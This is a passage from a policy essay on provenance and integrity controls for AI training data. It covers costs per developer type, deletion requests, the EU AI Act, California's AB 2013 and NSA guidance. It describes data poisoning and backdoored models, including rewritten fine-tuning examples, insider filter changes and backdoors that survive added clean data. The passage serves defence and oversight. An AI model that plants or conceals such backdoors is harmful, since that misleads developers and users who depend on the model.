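At the prices estimated in Banerjee and colleagues' *Human or Synthetic?*, the 50,000 examples would cost about $39,300, so the regime would raise the cost of the data by roughly half. For the larger dataset, it would add about 3%. The small developer's percentage would fall quickly with repeated purchases, because most of the engineering only has to be done once. If the developer bought ten such datasets in a year from the same vendor, the regime would cost about $2,700 for each, or 7% of the price of the data.

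Developers can also cut the cost of reading examples, which is 67 cents each at one minute per example. A synthetic example costs one to two cents to make, so discarding it and generating another is much cheaper than reading it, provided the generator itself isn't under suspicion. A human-written example costs $1.30, so it is worth reading, although a good contract would make the vendor replace it for free.

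Reading a random sample would save even more. The larger developer could read 6% of its million quarantined examples for $40,000. If 200 of the million were altered and a reviewer recognised only one in ten of the altered examples they read, they would still have about a 70% chance of catching at least one. The developer could then use the lineage record to find others from the same source. Sampling would not catch altered examples that never reached quarantine.

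### A frontier laboratory

A laboratory that spends $39 million on examples can afford everything in the table. It can also afford most of the storage measures Banerjee and Aarne recommend, such as drives that nobody can overwrite, copies in several places, and a rule that two people must approve any change to a dataset.

The laboratory's main difficulty is the number of suppliers. CoSAI warns that companies often deal with partners at different levels of maturity and need a fallback when one provides only a basic signature. The laboratory could admit data with a full signed history, check samples of data that has only a signed delivery, and quarantine unsigned data. Requiring a full history from every supplier would probably leave it with too little data.

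Some measures are expensive even for a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing a snapshot of the model at every training step, but expect this to cause major storage bottlenecks. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. At the storage price above, 1,000 snapshots would cost about $600,000 a year to store. A full record would also include the optimiser's state, which usually takes more space than the weights.

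Other measures slow the work down. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that separate teams work on different filters, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They concede this makes people less productive, could produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few who do understand all of it.

### A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model

The coding assistant's developer is a company of this kind. It can afford to hash each delivery, sign every step, run an admission gate and require a second approver. It can also audit its one vendor and rerun the whole fine-tuning job on rented GPUs. A frontier laboratory could hardly do such a rerun with its largest models.

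*AI Data Security* recommends that developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and that users be cautious without such an assurance. A company that downloads a free model has no contract with its publisher, so it cannot require this certification. If it also cannot afford to investigate the model, it can record the model's digest, choose a publisher with a reputation to lose, and watch for announcements.

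The company also has little bargaining power with a large vendor. It might get a signature on each delivery, because signing costs the vendor almost nothing, but it is less likely to get the more useful records of how long each annotator took.

### A volunteer project

Volunteers who maintain a public dataset can publish digests, keep old versions, sign each release through a GitHub account and require two maintainers to approve changes. None of this costs money. The full pipeline in the table would take 160 hours, or 20 weeks for someone working one day a week, but signing a finished folder with an existing tool might take an afternoon.

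Volunteer projects can't afford audits, paid reviewers or special hardware. *AI Data Security* advises any organisation that lacks the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists, but many volunteer projects would have to give up if they followed this advice. A more realistic option is to start from a fixed snapshot whose digest someone else has published, and to tell users which parts nobody has inspected.

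One advantage volunteers have over companies is that they can publish everything. Anyone can rerun an open project's filters and compare the digests, so strangers can do checks that a company would have to pay for.

### Practical obstacles

Most developers already have datasets with no records. AB 2013, a California law on training data, has made the missing records a legal problem too. Perkins Coie, a law firm, noted that the law might require developers to compile documentation retrospectively, and Goodwin (2025), another law firm, calls assembling it one of the main difficulties. For tamper detection, a developer can treat an old dataset like an undocumented download, signing it as it is today and recording its earlier history as "unknown". A reconstructed history would look better in an audit but would rest on people's memories. The developer can spend its inspection time on the datasets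 it still uses.

Suppliers worry that provenance records will reveal their methods and customers. Even an entry in Sigstore's public log shows who signed something and when, so a competitor could infer how often a supplier delivers. Only the buyer and perhaps an auditor need the records, so the supplier can use a private log instead, as long as someone independent keeps a copy. A supplier that controls the only copy could rewrite it.

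Annotators have a stronger claim to privacy, because a record of who wrote each example also shows what each person did during the working day. The vendor can give each annotator a code and keep the list of names to itself. The developer can still find every example by annotator 4417 without knowing who that is.

Deletion requests are harder to reconcile with permanent records. *AI Data Security* recommends an append-only database but accepts that developers may need to delete old material. If annotator 4,417 has a legal right to have 40 examples deleted, the developer can handle the request as follows.

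1. It removes the examples and creates a new version of the dataset, with a signed record that says 40 examples were deleted on request.
2. It keeps their old digests, so the Merkle tree for the earlier version still works.
3. It deletes the secret random numbers that went into those digests, so that nobody can use the digests to test guesses about the deleted text.
4. For copies on drives that can't be overwritten, it destroys the encryption key for that annotator's examples. This works only if it encrypted each annotator's work with a separate key from the start.

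Once the developer deletes the 40 examples, nobody can rerun the original training. A dishonest annotator could even use a deletion request to destroy evidence of bad examples, so the developer should inspect the examples before deleting them.

*AI Data Security* suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that the data are free from known compromised material. A vendor can truthfully sign this even if it has never checked the data, because the certificate covers only what is known. Some vendors will refuse to sign anything. A developer that still wants their data can keep them in a separate file so that it can retrain without them. It can also offer a higher price for signed data, which may persuade more vendors than a warning would.

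Finally, staff will find ways around a gate that gets in their way. Banerjee and Aarne describe many security measures as "productivity taxes" that put companies off, and call for research into versions that are easier to use. A developer could run the gate in warning-only mode for a month and fix the most common false alarms before it blocks anything. Engineers also need an official way to make an exception, because without one they tend to make unofficial ones, such as copying the data to a personal folder. If each exception needs a second person's approval and expires after a few days, the developer at least has a list of them.

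### What official bodies require or recommend

Two of the three main official texts require developers to publicly disclose what kinds of data went into a model. The third recommends verifiable integrity, which means someone can check whether the data have changed.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Type | Would it expose a covert change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's public summary of training content | Binding; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | Disclosure | No |
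| California's AB 2013 | Binding since 1 January 2026; a court challenge is pending | Disclosure | No |
| *AI Data Security*, from the NSA and partner agencies | Voluntary guidance since May 2025 | Verifiable integrity | Often in storage, sometimes in processing or at the start of training, rarely at the source |

#### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the summary must cover public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. Providers must also describe the removal of illegal content and any processing relevant to copyright. The summary is mainly meant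 to help people exercise their rights, such as authors who want to know whether a model was trained on their books.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty a year after it began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The same announcement mentions delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, but those rules are separate from this duty. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises companies to keep their summaries complete, up to date and consistent with their other documents.

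A consistency check might reveal that a provider left out an entire source, but not that 200 examples were rewritten, because the summary describes categories of data and would be just as accurate after the change. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models, so it often won't cover a company that only fine-tunes one as a coding assistant.

Enforcement may also be limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

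#### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 covers fine-tuning more directly. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines training to include fine-tuning and counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a substantial modification. The coding assistant's developer would therefore have to publish a summary of the training data before offering the assistant to the public in California, though a tool for its own staff would be exempt.

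The current version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 3111*, lists twelve items. They include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, any cleaning and its purpose, and the dates of collection and first use. The twelfth is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. Under this item, the developer can choose to explain why it needed synthetic data and doesn't have to name the model that generated the data.

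AB 2013 defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits a model that writes variations on existing examples, but it fits less well when a model answers prompts from scratch. In the second case, a developer that read the definition narrowly might answer "no" when asked whether it used synthetic data generation.

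The coding assistant's developer could truthfully publish that the data came from a commercial vendor and an open-weight model, that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, that it removed near-duplicates to improve quality, and that it used synthetic data. All of this would still be true if an intruder rewrote 200 examples in storage, an insider changed the filter, the training job read 500 unlisted examples, or Harbor Coder had a backdoor. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face, but even that overstates its value for detecting tampering.

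xAI, which develops the Grok models, has sued to block California's AB 2013, so the law may not survive in its present form. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it during the case and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

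#### The guidance from the NSA and its partners

*AI Data Security* is much closer to the regime that would expose tampering. The US agencies wrote it with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government departments, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They recommend that data curators publish a digest of all raw data and that buyers sign each dataset on arrival. They also recommend that the original carry a signature and that anyone who later revises it sign their revision. The recommendation explicitly covers fine-tuning data and human feedback.

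The guidance also recommends that the training job verify the certificate of the database holding the data when training begins. If the check fails, the guidance says the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. This check would stop the job from reading a database that an intruder had tampered with, provided the certificate covers the contents and not just the owner's identity. It would also prevent the substitution of another database if the job can read only from the one it verified.

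A signed revision offers less protection against an insider, who can sign a bad change, but it still records who made the change.

One piece of the agencies' advice is outdated. They suggest reducing the effect of poisoned examples by adding clean ones until they outnumber the poison and the model "forgets" it. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times as many clean examples made little difference to a backdoor. Developers should follow the guidance on signatures but not this suggestion.

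### What the laboratories say

The leading laboratories have published more about where their data comes from than about how they protect it. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013 groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's disclosure lists broad groups too. Neither company has to give more detail, and a buyer could not use such lists to check individual files.

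CoSAI's guidance on signing is the closest thing to a shared public position on integrity. People from Google and NVIDIA edited it, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical steering committee. However, the guidance and its NVIDIA case study are mainly about models. NVIDIA reports that adding signatures to its publishing process was seamless, which is encouraging, but signing a finished model is much easier than recording the history of forty suppliers' data.

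A laboratory may have good reasons to keep its defences private. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attackers find it harder to get past filters they know nothing about. But a laboratory could still say that it signs every dataset and checks the signature before training, because this wouldn't reveal how its filters work. Until laboratories make such statements and let someone test them, outsiders can't tell a laboratory with strong private controls from one with none.

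### Whether companies will pay for this themselves

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies' own incentives will lead them to invest enough in integrity. They compare integrity with availability, which means keeping a service running. An outage immediately reduces revenue and annoys customers, so companies invest in preventing outages. A hidden backdoor may cost a company nothing for months, and much of the eventual harm could fall on users or on national security. Companies want to protect their reputations, but their security teams have limited resources, competing priorities and pressure to release models quickly.

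CoSAI is more optimistic and expects producers that invest in security to earn more trust and a larger market share. This could work where buyers insist on signatures, as banks or hospitals might. But most buyers can't see whether a developer checked its fine-tuning data, so they have little reason to pay extra for that check. CoSAI also writes that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. That seems wrong, because although a signature can prove that someone else altered a file after release, it can also prove that the producer released the bad file.

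The cost estimate slightly complicates Banerjee and Aarne's argument. If provenance adds only about 3% to a large laboratory's data budget, money is a poor explanation for not doing it. Lost speed and a lack of demand are more plausible, and government action could address the lack of demand.

Their main proposals avoid new regulation. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary standards at three levels, based on the attacker's resources. The first level would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the second against about a hundred people with up to $10 million, and the third against a leading state with a thousand people and close to $1 billion. The standards would cover data provenance, and government buyers could use them as a benchmark.

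They also propose that the government test AI companies by organising attacks on them. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, while specialist firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which NSA staff using publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in US military networks. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

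Such tests would be particularly useful for provenance, because a company can have perfect paperwork but never have switched on its gate. A test team could alter 200 examples at each of the five points where tampering can occur and see which changes the company noticed. But Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified, apart from anonymised lessons. Government buyers could act on the results, but ordinary customers would still have to choose without seeing them.

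Another proposal is a centre where laboratories and security agencies share information about attacks. Companies might fear that sharing details of poisoned data would break antitrust law, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend explicit legal protection. The centre could also provide the recall system that datasets lack. A laboratory that found a poisoned batch could send the batch's digests to the others, which could search their own records for matches without anyone revealing the data.

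### The case against mandates

Opponents of AB 2013 have mostly argued about secrecy. In court, xAI said the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The company argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect, that the law is too vague, and that it unconstitutionally compels speech. Industry groups objected before the law passed. A California State Assembly analysis lists the Chamber of Progress as opposed to the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless it was amended.

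In a brief supporting California's AI transparency law, researchers and two AI policy organisations told the appeals court that problems in hidden training data can't be reliably assessed from a model's outputs alone (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). Lamerton and Roger's failed audits support this argument, but the high-level summaries that the brief defends would not have exposed the secret loyalty either.

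The trade secret objection is much weaker against a law that requires developers to keep signed records. A properly computed digest reveals nothing of practical use about the data, and an auditor can check a signature without publishing a list of suppliers. Such a law could therefore require less public disclosure than AB 2013 and still do more to expose tampering.

Another objection, cost, applies to any mandate. A laboratory could easily afford the first-year cost of about $20,700, but most volunteers could not, and AB 2013 shows that legislators don't always include a size threshold. Banerjee and Aarne would limit requirements to frontier systems for this reason. Smaller suppliers would still be affected, because laboratories would pass the requirements on in their contracts, but those suppliers would have a paying customer.

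Legal rules also go out of date. If a legislature had copied the May 2025 guidance into law, developers might now have to add clean data that do little good. A company that signs only because the law requires it will also look for the cheapest way to comply, such as a script that signs whatever file it finds. The script's signatures would be valid, but the developer would have spent the money without checking anything.

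These objections favour a narrow duty over a detailed one. A legislature could require frontier developers to record a digest of every fine-tuning dataset on arrival, keep a signed history up to the training run, and let an independent auditor test that history with planted changes. It could leave formats and filters to standards that experts can revise. The audits would still need people who understand both security and machine learning, and the experience of the EU's AI Office suggests that governments may find hiring them harder than writing the rule.
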